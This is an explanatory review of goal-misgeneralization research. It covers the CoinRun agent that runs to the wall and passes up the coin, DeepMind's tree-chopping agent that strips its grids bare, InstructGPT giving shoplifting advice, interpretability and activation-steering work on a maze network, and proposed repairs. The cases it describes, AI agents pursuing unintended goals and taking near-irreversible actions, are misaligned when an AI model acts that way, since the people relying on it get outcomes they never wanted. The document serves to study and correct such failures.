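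The two teams were less independent than their methods. Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind paper's two lead authors, had advised the camp team and proposed the term "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and having two names for the same thing. Laurent Orseau, also at DeepMind, ran Langosco and colleagues' gridworld test of whether behaviour looks goal-directed, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger. He joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, so he isn't listed on the official conference version. These links matter little for the CoinRun result, because anyone can check it by watching the agent play.

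### A category that doesn't need rewards

Langosco and colleagues had defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. The DeepMind researchers wanted a definition that would fit any system that learns, and built it from two ideas:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as brief retraining or a better prompt, is enough to make it do the task well there.
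- Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization then means that, in the new setting, the model can do the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to search through plans or to represent a goal internally, so mesa-optimization is a special case.

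The capability condition makes the definition stricter than the camp team's in one respect. When a CoinRun agent jumps against the far wall with a coin visible behind it, this would be a capability failure if teaching it to turn round took about as long as training a new agent. The researchers call their account of capability provisional, and they don't set a threshold for "quickly".

Their simplest example has no neural network at all. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice, and learns her tastes by searching for three weights that explain her past choices. It multiplies the weights by the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, adds up the results, and books the flight with the highest total. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2:

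| Flight | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, daytime | −13 | 3 |

The assistant picks the first flight with either set of weights, so this choice can't reveal the mistake. But when several non-stop flights are available, it books an expensive one at night, the opposite of what Alice wants.

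Researchers found one of the larger examples by accident, in an agent from an earlier DeepMind project on cultural transmission (learning by watching others). The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know, and during training it can often follow a partner that does. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a random player. Its input includes its latest reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. When its view was turned upside down, the agent just got stuck, which is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

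In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe a case of goal misgeneralization without reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model in the example asked for their values first. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Asking at least one question had been correct in every example.

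InstructGPT is the most realistic case, but the least certain to be goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This is goal misgeneralization if the people rating its answers would have preferred a polite refusal. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the advice, which would mean the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another.

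These examples show that the failure can occur in many settings, but they don't measure how often it does. In the forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, Maximilian Kaufmann asked how much effort it had taken to get the results. Shah replied from memory that the team had tried many other ideas that never worked well enough to publish. In one, they expected that a model that had learned to summarize news would invent facts when summarizing essays. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was more strange than competent.

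### Cutting down the last tree

In DeepMind's tree gridworld, the agent changes its own situation by getting better at chopping trees, whereas in CoinRun a researcher makes the change by moving the coin. The gridworld is 10 by 10 and starts with ten trees, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops. The world never resets and the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test. At any moment, everything the agent has experienced so far counts as its training.

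Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. If there are $n$ trees and $n$ is below 10, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

which works out as follows:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
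| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

In the long run, the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow, so it does best by keeping the grid fairly full. Going from nine trees to one cuts growth by about 70%, and chopping down the last one nearly stops it.

To see how the agent's habits changed, the researchers took copies of it from different points in training and put each on grids with a fixed number of trees, where every felled tree grew back at once. They scored how many it chopped on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is always going for trees. Training went through these stages:

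1. The agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees.
2. It learns to chop, and its reward rises. Up to this point, getting better at chopping has always paid.
3. It goes on chopping when only one to three trees are left. Most of the grids go bare, and for a long time there is almost no reward.
4. It learns to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recover.
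5. It ends up ignoring trees when there are six or fewer and chopping eagerly when there are seven or more. The grids now usually hold six to nine.

A single agent learned from 256 grids at once, so the grids amount to one run. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a discussion between two participants at a 2022 summer school where Shah and Krueger had both spoken, treats the number of grids as a sign that the result is reproducible. The DeepMind researchers saw the same pattern with other seeds, which is better evidence of reproducibility.

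The many grids help the agent recover. If all of them are bare, a tree appears somewhere about every 3,900 steps, which gives the agent occasional experience to learn from. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered. They use this result to answer people who expect continual learning to solve the problem, arguing that an agent can do something irreversible before it has learned not to.

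Whether the agent had the wrong goal in stage 3 is debatable. The researchers argue that its experience until then fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", and that it acted on something close to the second. A reader of their forum post called this a capability failure and was rather impressed that the agent needed only one mistake to learn from. The objection has some force, because an agent that has hardly ever seen a sparse grid has had little chance to learn what happens there. DeepMind's definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent could have chopped sustainably after a little tuning. Its slow recovery doesn't settle whether it could, since a bare grid offers almost nothing to learn from. CoinRun is the clearer demonstration, because the agent there visibly passes up a reward within reach.

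The tree gridworld was also a simplification of the team's earlier game, Monster Gridworld, in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection. Agents trained in short episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting extra shields after the monsters had gone. The team wanted a never-ending version but, as Shah recalled, couldn't find a training algorithm that learned to play it. They removed the shields, and with some adjustments to the training settings, the tree version worked fairly quickly.

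### Treechop

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety. Its *Unit 3*, on goal misgeneralization, lists DeepMind's paper among the main readings and the camp team's among the optional ones. According to its *Template Session Plan*, participants in the spring 2024 course spent about seven weeks on readings and discussions, then four on a project of their own, with short weekly meetings for feedback.

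One participant, Amy Andrews, set out to rebuild the tree gridworld and described the work in *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024). DeepMind had released no code or images for it, as Andrews confirmed with the researchers, so Andrews had to work from the description in DeepMind's paper. Andrews originally planned to replicate the whole experiment and then study the trained agent's internals, wanting experience of building reinforcement learning environments and, eventually, a detailed understanding of how this one failure arises.

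Andrews built Treechop, a new game for Procgen with its own pixel art. Andrews had never used C++, the language of the Procgen games, and started from the code of one existing game before switching to Miner, which had closer mechanics. Treechop has a 10 by 10 and a 20 by 20 version, and an option for felled trees to leave stumps for a while. Andrews connected it to the camp team's published training code and got a PPO agent to start learning on an ordinary processor. Much of the effort went into old software packages that wouldn't install or work together.

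Andrews didn't run the experiment itself. The recorded agent had played for about 100,000 steps, which took roughly an hour. At DeepMind's growth rate, a bare grid would need ten times as many steps, on average, to grow one tree, so the run was too short to show the collapse and recovery. Andrews planned 30 hours on a V100 GPU, at an estimated £45, but first had to learn to use rented machines without running up a large bill. The code also still needed a way to count the trees and measure how strongly the agent sought them out. Andrews chose to drop these steps, and listed knowing when to cut a project down as one of the lessons learned.

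A full run would not have replicated DeepMind's experiment exactly. DeepMind's agent received the grid as 288 ones and zeros, while a Procgen agent receives an image of 12,288 numbers. Treechop also replaces V-MPO with PPO. If Treechop's agent never stripped the grid bare, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. Using Procgen made the training code reusable but the learning problem harder, and a plain grid might have suited a four-week replication better. Andrews's project was still one of the course's top submissions.

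Few other course replications seem to have been published, and even fewer hackathon replications. An open-source package, *jaxgmg*, includes fast versions of Monster Gridworld and a simplified cultural-transmission game. It can simulate about 600,000 steps of Monster Gridworld per second on a laptop, not counting any learning. A tree game called "Forest recovery" and a simplified CoinRun are still on its to-do list.

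DeepMind now teaches goal misgeneralization in a 75-minute introductory course. In Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, students sort several failures by whether the training data was wrong and whether the system acted competently towards a goal. The cases include InstructGPT's harmful advice, and "It depends" is one of the possible answers.

The closest thing to another course replication is *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a final project from the ARENA bootcamp. Its author looked for the source of the failure inside a maze-solving network that other researchers were already studying, and didn't train a new agent.

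## The maze-solving network and activation steering

The network in that ARENA project is one of 15 maze agents from Langosco's test of how far the cheese had to move. Each agent was trained with the cheese in a different-sized region around the top right corner. In early 2023, a MATS team examined the internals of the agent trained with a 5 by 5 region to find out what it was pursuing. Two months later, members of the team were using one of their maze techniques to change what a language model writes.

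### An agent that sometimes goes for the cheese

Alex Turner led the team as a MATS mentor, with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer as participants. Monte MacDiarmid, an independent researcher, wrote much of the underlying code. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues published the team's first results in a March 2023 forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues followed it in October 2023 with a paper of the same title.

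All the main findings come from the existing network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Mini also retrained a copy, which confirmed that this kind of agent gets the cheese nearly every time in training. The team chose the existing network because it misgeneralizes only partly. When the cheese is somewhere new, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In one maze, it came within three squares of the cheese and continued to the corner.

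Turner expected a mixture like this. He favours "shard theory", the view that training gives an agent several goals, or shards, which different situations activate. To guard against hindsight, the team members each wrote down predictions during the project. Before releasing any results, they also published a questionnaire as the first post in the series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), which Turner posted under his forum name, TurnTrout. Among other things, they asked readers whether the network would turn out to have a single objective that it plans towards, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder. Turner promised to share the results even if they were unimpressive. Unfortunately, he ran the project's most striking experiment before writing down what he expected.

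### Predicting which way the mouse will turn

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't reveal which of the two it is heading for. The team therefore studied mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the 5 by 5 region where it was placed during training. This left 5,239 runs.

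The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. To do better, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3)}}$$

All three features are distances, and their weights were negative, so greater distances make the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The team fitted the weights to four fifths of the mazes and tested them on the rest.

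| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Using the three distances removes well over a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent samples its moves from the actor's probabilities. The choice between cheese and corner therefore depends on the maze's layout, mostly on how close the cheese is to where it used to be.

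The last feature interested the team most. If an agent simply maximized discounted reward, its choices would depend on how many steps away the cheese is, but not on how near it looks across a wall. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing for an effect of visual distance, and the regression found one. The evidence for it is weak, though. Leaving the feature out lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, partly because the number of steps provides much of the same information. When the team repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, including this one, the other two weights were negative every time, but the weight on visual distance was zero for three networks and positive for one. Mini and colleagues say they are more cautious about this feature than about the number of steps.

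### Subtracting the cheese

Turner's first idea for changing the network's behaviour was to record its activations with and without cheese in the maze and subtract the difference. The team did this about halfway through the network, at a layer with 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations.

Write $A(m, c, p)$ for the activations at this layer when the maze is $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $p$. With the mouse on its starting square $s$, the "cheese vector" is

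$$v = A(m, c, s) - A(m, \varnothing, s)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that there is no cheese. For the rest of the run, the team changed the activations at every step to

$$A'(m, c, p) = A(m, c, p) + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha = -1$ to subtract the vector. This is activation steering: the weights stay as they were, and the change lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector. A network with only two activations at this layer shows how it works:

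1. With the cheese in the maze and the mouse at the start, the activations are (1, 3).
2. With the cheese erased, they are (0, 2), so $v$ = (1, 1).
3. Later in the run the mouse is somewhere else, and the activations are (4, 2).
4. Subtracting $v$ gives (3, 1), and the remaining layers choose a move from those numbers.

On the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so it is almost certain to work there, but the result everywhere else is uncertain. If the activations without cheese at the later position were (3.2, 0.5), the edit would come close to them but not match them exactly.

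Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the network. The method was also much simpler than the edits in *Understanding RL Vision*, because Turner needed only two screens, while those edits drew on thousands of frames.

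Two failures helped to explain what the vector does. Adding it ($\alpha = +1$) didn't make the mouse seek the cheese more, and a vector from one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. That would explain both failures, since strengthening the signal from cheese the network already detects wouldn't change the mouse's behavior, and blocking detection at one location wouldn't affect cheese elsewhere. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave exactly as if the cheese had been removed, but in a few it didn't, so the explanation is incomplete.

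The effect also appears in other networks. Turner had given an 80% chance that the method would visibly work on at least seven of the other 14. It worked on all those that ever go out of their way for cheese, although the result is ambiguous for the network trained on a 2 by 2 region, which rarely does. He judged this by looking at maps of the mouse's moves, which can reveal a large effect but don't measure its size.

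### Eleven channels and a single activation

Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese vector changed most and found that channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moves, the positive patch moves with it. The team found 11 such channels among the 128 by eye.

A channel can follow the cheese without having any effect on the mouse, so the team tested the 11 channels by swapping in activations from other mazes:

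1. Take a maze with the mouse on the decision square and note its most probable move.
2. Make a second maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place, run the network on it and record the 11 channels.
3. Run the network on the first maze again, but overwrite the 11 channels with the recorded ones before the later layers use them.
4. Do the same with a maze whose cheese is somewhere else, and compare the results.

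If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap in step 3 should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, it changed the most probable move 11% of the time, so the channels also carry some other information that affects the mouse. When the cheese was elsewhere, the most probable move changed 40% of the time. We shouldn't expect this figure to be close to 100%, because a mouse that was already heading for the corner may keep going wherever the cheese seems to be.

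A second measure gave a weaker result. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the swaps changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was elsewhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels picked at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The chosen channels do respond to the cheese's position and the others don't, but Turner had expected a bigger gap. Averaging over every square may hide the effect, because a few large changes at forks are diluted by the many squares where the mouse has only one sensible move.

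Turner then set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, as if the cheese were at that point, and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for locations near the usual route from the bottom left to the top right. A team member guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about 11 activations instead of one would steer the mouse to the top left corner about half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

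For the paper, the team measured this with a "normalized path probability". If the direct path to a square takes $t$ steps, and the network gives the right move at step $i$ the probability $\pi_i$, the measure is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_i\right)^{1/t}$$

This is a typical probability per step, which makes near and distant squares comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 over all target squares when the team edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 per step, the mouse would make all ten moves of a ten-step path without a misstep only about 1% of the time ($0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$). Its chance of eventually arriving is higher, because it can hesitate or turn back and still get there.

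Putting real cheese on the target square drew the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other ways of detecting cheese that they hadn't found.

### A motive or a belief

The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader of their post asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Secretly moving the pin on a traveller's map would send them to the wrong place without changing what they want.

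Grietzer answered that several channels track the cheese and seem to start different computations, each making the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For instance, setting an activation in channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while channel 88 works much like channel 55. These differences shouldn't appear if the network used a single map for every purpose. Another reply said that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the network draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese. By that definition, changing the agent's estimate of the cheese's location is one way to change its motivation. The reply added that any motive, examined closely enough, will break down into parts that don't look like motives.

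The reader accepted this last point but thought the difference would matter in a more capable system. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways, so editing its beliefs wouldn't reliably make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. The reply's author agreed and said the main aim was to understand how goals form rather than to control advanced AI this way.

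The reader's description of channel 55 seems more natural given the evidence from the maze. The channel's positive values mark a position, and the cheese vector works much as if the network were blind to what is at a position. A different experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose someone retrained the network to avoid cheese, and channel 55 still marked where the cheese was. If setting an activation there now drove the mouse away from that spot, the channel would be a map that the network can use for either goal.

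### The channel that means "up"

The MATS team mostly studied how the network represents the cheese. In the ARENA project *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (Betley, 2023), Jan Betley worked backwards from the mouse's moves to find where the network goes wrong. According to MATS, Betley had been a software developer for over a decade before moving into AI safety that year. O'Rourke and McDougall report in *ARENA 2.0* that ARENA's organizers found the project particularly impressive.

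Betley made two mazes that differ by a single wall, so the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other, and looked for activations that changed a lot between them. One of the strongest differences was in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer. Its activations added up to 36.7 when the way to the cheese was up and 1.9 when it was right. The pattern held in rotated versions of the mazes and in random mazes.

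Betley then compared training-like mazes, which had the cheese in the top right region, with mazes that had it elsewhere. Betley used 1,000 mazes of each kind in which the mouse was on a decision square and the activations in channel 121 added up to more than 30.

| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes up, to the cheese | Mouse goes up, to the corner | Mouse goes another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right region, as in training | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
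| Elsewhere | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.9% |

The mouse follows the signal about equally often whether the cheese is in its usual region or elsewhere. But the signal nearly always points to the cheese when the cheese is in that region, and usually points to the corner when it isn't. Betley notes that part of this difference may come from the choice of mazes, because decision squares are closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the top right.

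To check that the channel causes the upward moves, Betley set it to zero and ran the agent in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The original agent found the cheese in 40% of them and the edited one in 52%. The edited agent succeeded in 157 mazes where the original had failed and failed in 35 where the original had succeeded, an imbalance far too large to be chance.

This locates part of the failure but doesn't repair it. Betley chose mazes in which a tendency to go up does the most harm, and the same channel guides the mouse correctly in training mazes, so removing it could well hurt performance there. In 42% of the test mazes, neither version found the cheese. Other channels give similar signals, including channel 73 for "right". Betley hypothesizes that many such components each push for a move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that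 the last layers add up the pushes. This leaves open why these components respond to the route to the corner. Betley's "wild guess" was that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and later learned to go to the cheese, but never entirely lost the first habit.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later tested whether one of the maze networks heads for the corner or merely tends to go up. They drew a maze where going left brought the mouse closer to the corner and going up didn't, and the network assigned 96% probability to going left. They also considered whether the mouse goes to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. When they put it in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, it didn't head straight for the cheese, which counts against the idea. These tests used individual hand-made mazes, so they illustrate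 the mouse's behaviour but don't show how common it is.

### A vector for the corner

The team had found only one vector, which hid the cheese, and it might have been a curiosity. When Turner grew optimistic about using the method on language models, a teammate objected that if it were so powerful, they should have found more than one vector in the maze. Turner agreed. He had already tried and failed to find another in January, and he decided to be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find one within a day.

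This time, as Turner recounts in *Maze-solving agents* (2023), he thought for five minutes and gave his first idea a 30% chance of working. It used an observation of Grietzer's, that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path reaching right into that corner of the screen. Turner opened such a path in a maze $m$ to make a second maze, $m^{+}$, and took the difference:

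$$w = A(m^{+}, c, s) - A(m, c, s)$$

(The formula in the paper's main text differs, but the paper's appendix and Turner's post both describe the open-path maze minus the original.) When he added $w$ in the original maze, the mouse headed for the corner more strongly. In some mazes it had previously stopped at a dead end short of the corner, and the vector fixed that. Subtracting the cheese vector at the same time also made the mouse ignore the cheese, so the two edits can work together.

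The limits resembled those of the cheese vector. Subtracting $w$ didn't make the mouse avoid the corner. In one maze, multiplying the vector by 5 or 10 had little more effect than multiplying it by 1, and multiplying it by 20 ruined the mouse's choices. Vectors often transferred between mazes, but one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one. This is probably because the game draws small mazes in the middle of the screen, surrounded by walls, so a small maze's top right corner is near the centre of a large maze. If so, this vector also marks a place on the screen rather than the maze's top right corner.

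Turner wrote that he didn't understand why adding vectors to the network's activations works. The later layers are far from linear, and they weren't trained on activations with a vector added.

### From the maze to language models

In the March post, the team generalized the trick into the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", the idea that methods this simple can deeply change many of the properties that matter for alignment, without retraining the model. For example, to make a model nicer, one would run it on a prompt that leads to nice answers and on one that doesn't, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add the resulting "niceness vector" whenever the model runs.

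Turner had written down how likely he thought several versions of this were, and the post shows how his estimates moved:

| Claim | Early in the project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as the buzzsaw edit in CoinRun | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

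His estimates fell because other vectors had failed in the maze, and because he realized that buzzsaws move around the screen, which is a problem for a vector that works at one position. They rose again after further results. He had also learned of related work by others on language models.

Some of that work was older than the maze project. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) used differences between such vectors to change the style of sentences. Turner got the idea for the cheese vector from work on a "truth vector" in language models. Another group had retrained a model, subtracted its old weights from its new ones, and used the difference to add or remove a skill. The MATS team's contribution was to show that such arithmetic could redirect an agent acting in an environment, with a vector from just two runs of the network.

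The language model experiments began almost at once. In his post on the corner vector, Turner mentions early work on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and asks readers to guess whether the team would find vectors for "truth-telling", "love", "accepting death" and "speaking French". The team posted *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, which linked back to the maze results, on 13 May 2023. The paper version, *Activation Addition*, followed in August. Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid were among its six authors.

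A year later, Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened one feature inside it. Turner returned to the maze post to claim credit for the 60% forecast, which he had made after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, and complained that people rarely cited the maze and GPT-2 papers. The forecast looks good, but "change a language model's values" could mean a shift in tone or a lasting change in what the model pursues. The post was more cautious about the stronger meaning. According to the post, whether the method would work "well or deeply or reliably" was another question, and one could probably not just subtract deception from a model.

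### How reliable steering turned out to be

Researchers have since tested reliability directly. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites the GPT-2 paper for the name "activation engineering" and studies a later version of the method, contrastive activation addition. Instead of one pair of inputs, it averages over many:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

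Here $a_i^{+}$ stands for the model's activations when it gives an answer that shows the behaviour, such as flattery, and $a_i^{-}$ for its activations when the answer doesn't. Earlier studies had found that such vectors shift many behaviours in the intended direction on average. But on individual questions the effect is often negligible or the opposite of what was intended, and some behaviours hardly respond. Strong steering can also degrade the text, and vectors often fail on prompts that differ from the ones used to produce them.

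To find out why, Braun examined 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences $a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$ pointed in similar directions, which Braun measured by the cosine of the angle between each difference and the average. The average alone doesn't show how similar the directions are. Suppose the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1) for one behaviour, and (2, 3) and (2, −3) for another. Both behaviours have the steering vector (2, 0), but the cosine is 0.89 for the first and 0.55 for the second, so the vector fits the second behaviour's examples much less well.

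Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Vectors made from seven styles of training prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to do well or badly on the same sets of questions. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

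The cheese vector had a simple form of this problem. Its direction depends on where the cheese is, so an average over mazes with the cheese in different places would mix many directions and fit no single maze well. The team could see this cause on the screen. For a behaviour such as flattery, nobody knows in advance what changes the vector's direction the way the cheese's position does. Researchers can still check whether a vector is likely to work before relying on it by measuring how closely the directions from different examples match. Braun's results come from one fairly small model from 2023 and from two-choice questions, so they are weaker evidence about larger models writing freely.

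## Attempts to make the agent pursue the coin

The simplest repair for the CoinRun agent is to place the coin randomly in a few training levels. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the failure became rarer as the share of such levels grew, and 2% was enough to make a big difference. Researchers have since tried three repairs that don't require anyone to suspect beforehand that the coin's position matters: showing the agent the new levels, letting it ask an expert, and searching the possible training levels for those where the agent does worst.

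### Two guesses at the reward

The first repair comes from Aligned AI, a company co-founded by Stuart Armstrong, who was no newcomer. According to AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he had been a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Concept extrapolation means taking concepts that a system learned in training and extending them safely to new situations. The company's method is called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Armstrong and colleagues applied it to CoinRun like this:

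1. Train an agent on standard levels and keep examples of situations that brought a reward and situations that didn't. Each example has two successive frames, to show how the character is moving, and a grey bar whose shade encodes the action.
2. Send the agent through 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right, and save the first 50 steps of each. Record no rewards.
3. Compare the new frames with the old ones and produce two candidate reward functions. Here, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
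4. Show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate, and let the person pick.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function in place of the real reward.

A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two functions.

In 2023 the algorithm behind the third step was proprietary. The paper does cite published methods of the same general kind. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a set of hypotheses that all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on new data, then choose between them with a little extra information, such as a few labels. Suppose a reward function can depend only on whether the agent is at a coin and whether it is at the end wall. Four simple functions then fit the standard levels perfectly:

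| Situation | "Coin" | "Wall" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the wall (seen in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither (seen in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin away from the wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall without a coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new levels supply the last two rows, where the functions disagree. Disagreement alone doesn't identify the right pair, because "both" and "either" disagree on the same rows as "coin" and "wall". Lee et al. penalize mutual information, which measures how much knowing one function's output reduces uncertainty about the other's. If the four situations are equally common, the mutual information is zero for "coin" and "wall" and about 0.12 bits for "both" and "either", so the penalty favours the pair a person would find natural.

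Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The last column below uses the same rough formula as before, which treats the levels where the baseline misses the coin as the ones where an agent has to pursue it on purpose.

| Agent | Got the coin | Share of the baseline's misses made up |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% |
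| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.70% | 36% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares the two agents' margins over the baseline (16.20 points against 3.63). The ACE agent collected only about 21% more coins than the standard agent, and it still missed the coin on 28% of levels. The paper doesn't report how many of these misses were deaths, or the score of an agent trained on such levels with the real reward, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement was left.

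The ACE agent's behaviour is more convincing than the percentages. On the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, even though the coin was visible behind the agent, the ACE agent went back for the coin. It learned this in 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the length of the standard agent's training, which suggests that turning round isn't hard to learn.

Some attraction to the wall may have survived the ACE agent's extra training. The agent learned the wrong goal first and the right one later, and in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, preferences from a first goal survived training on a second.

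Armstrong and colleagues emphasize that the agent receives no reward information from the new levels. But it does receive the levels themselves, which is a large concession because somebody has to know that the agent is about to face a different kind of level and let it explore and practise there before its behaviour counts. This is harmless in a game, but a self-driving car would have to meet the unfamiliar situation many times before it learned what to do.

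The company knew this was a limitation. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the aim was to need none, so that a system would find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. Fortune commented that a self-driving Uber would have needed this ability to avoid killing the woman it hit.

A single bit of human feedback was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possible goals to two, one of them was the intended goal, and a person could tell them apart from a pair of pictures. Choosing among eight candidates would take three bits, and choosing doesn't help if the intended goal isn't among the candidates.

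Some of the same people later published the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes incomplete correlations, where some labelled examples break the pattern, from complete ones, where none do. The correlation in CoinRun's standard levels is complete, so something other than the training data has to determine the right generalization.

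### Asking an expert

An agent that can't know the right goal might still notice that something is unusual and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. Three of its four authors were at Berkeley, and the fourth, Mohamad Danesh, was at McGill University.

The researchers used PPO to train a "weak" agent on standard levels and an "expert" agent on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, it either chose its own action or asked the expert to choose that one action. The researchers didn't set a fixed penalty for asking, because the value of a supervisor's time varies by setting. They compared methods by how often the agent got the coin for a given percentage of steps spent asking.

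The researchers' first five rules used the actor's uncertainty. Under one rule, the agent asks when the probability of the actor's most likely action falls below a threshold. Under another, it asks when the entropy of the action probabilities is too high, which means the probability is spread across several actions. The researchers set the thresholds by recording the same quantities on standard levels. For example, if the most likely action's probability was below 0.6 on 20% of the steps in those levels, a threshold of 0.6 makes the agent ask about 20% of the time.

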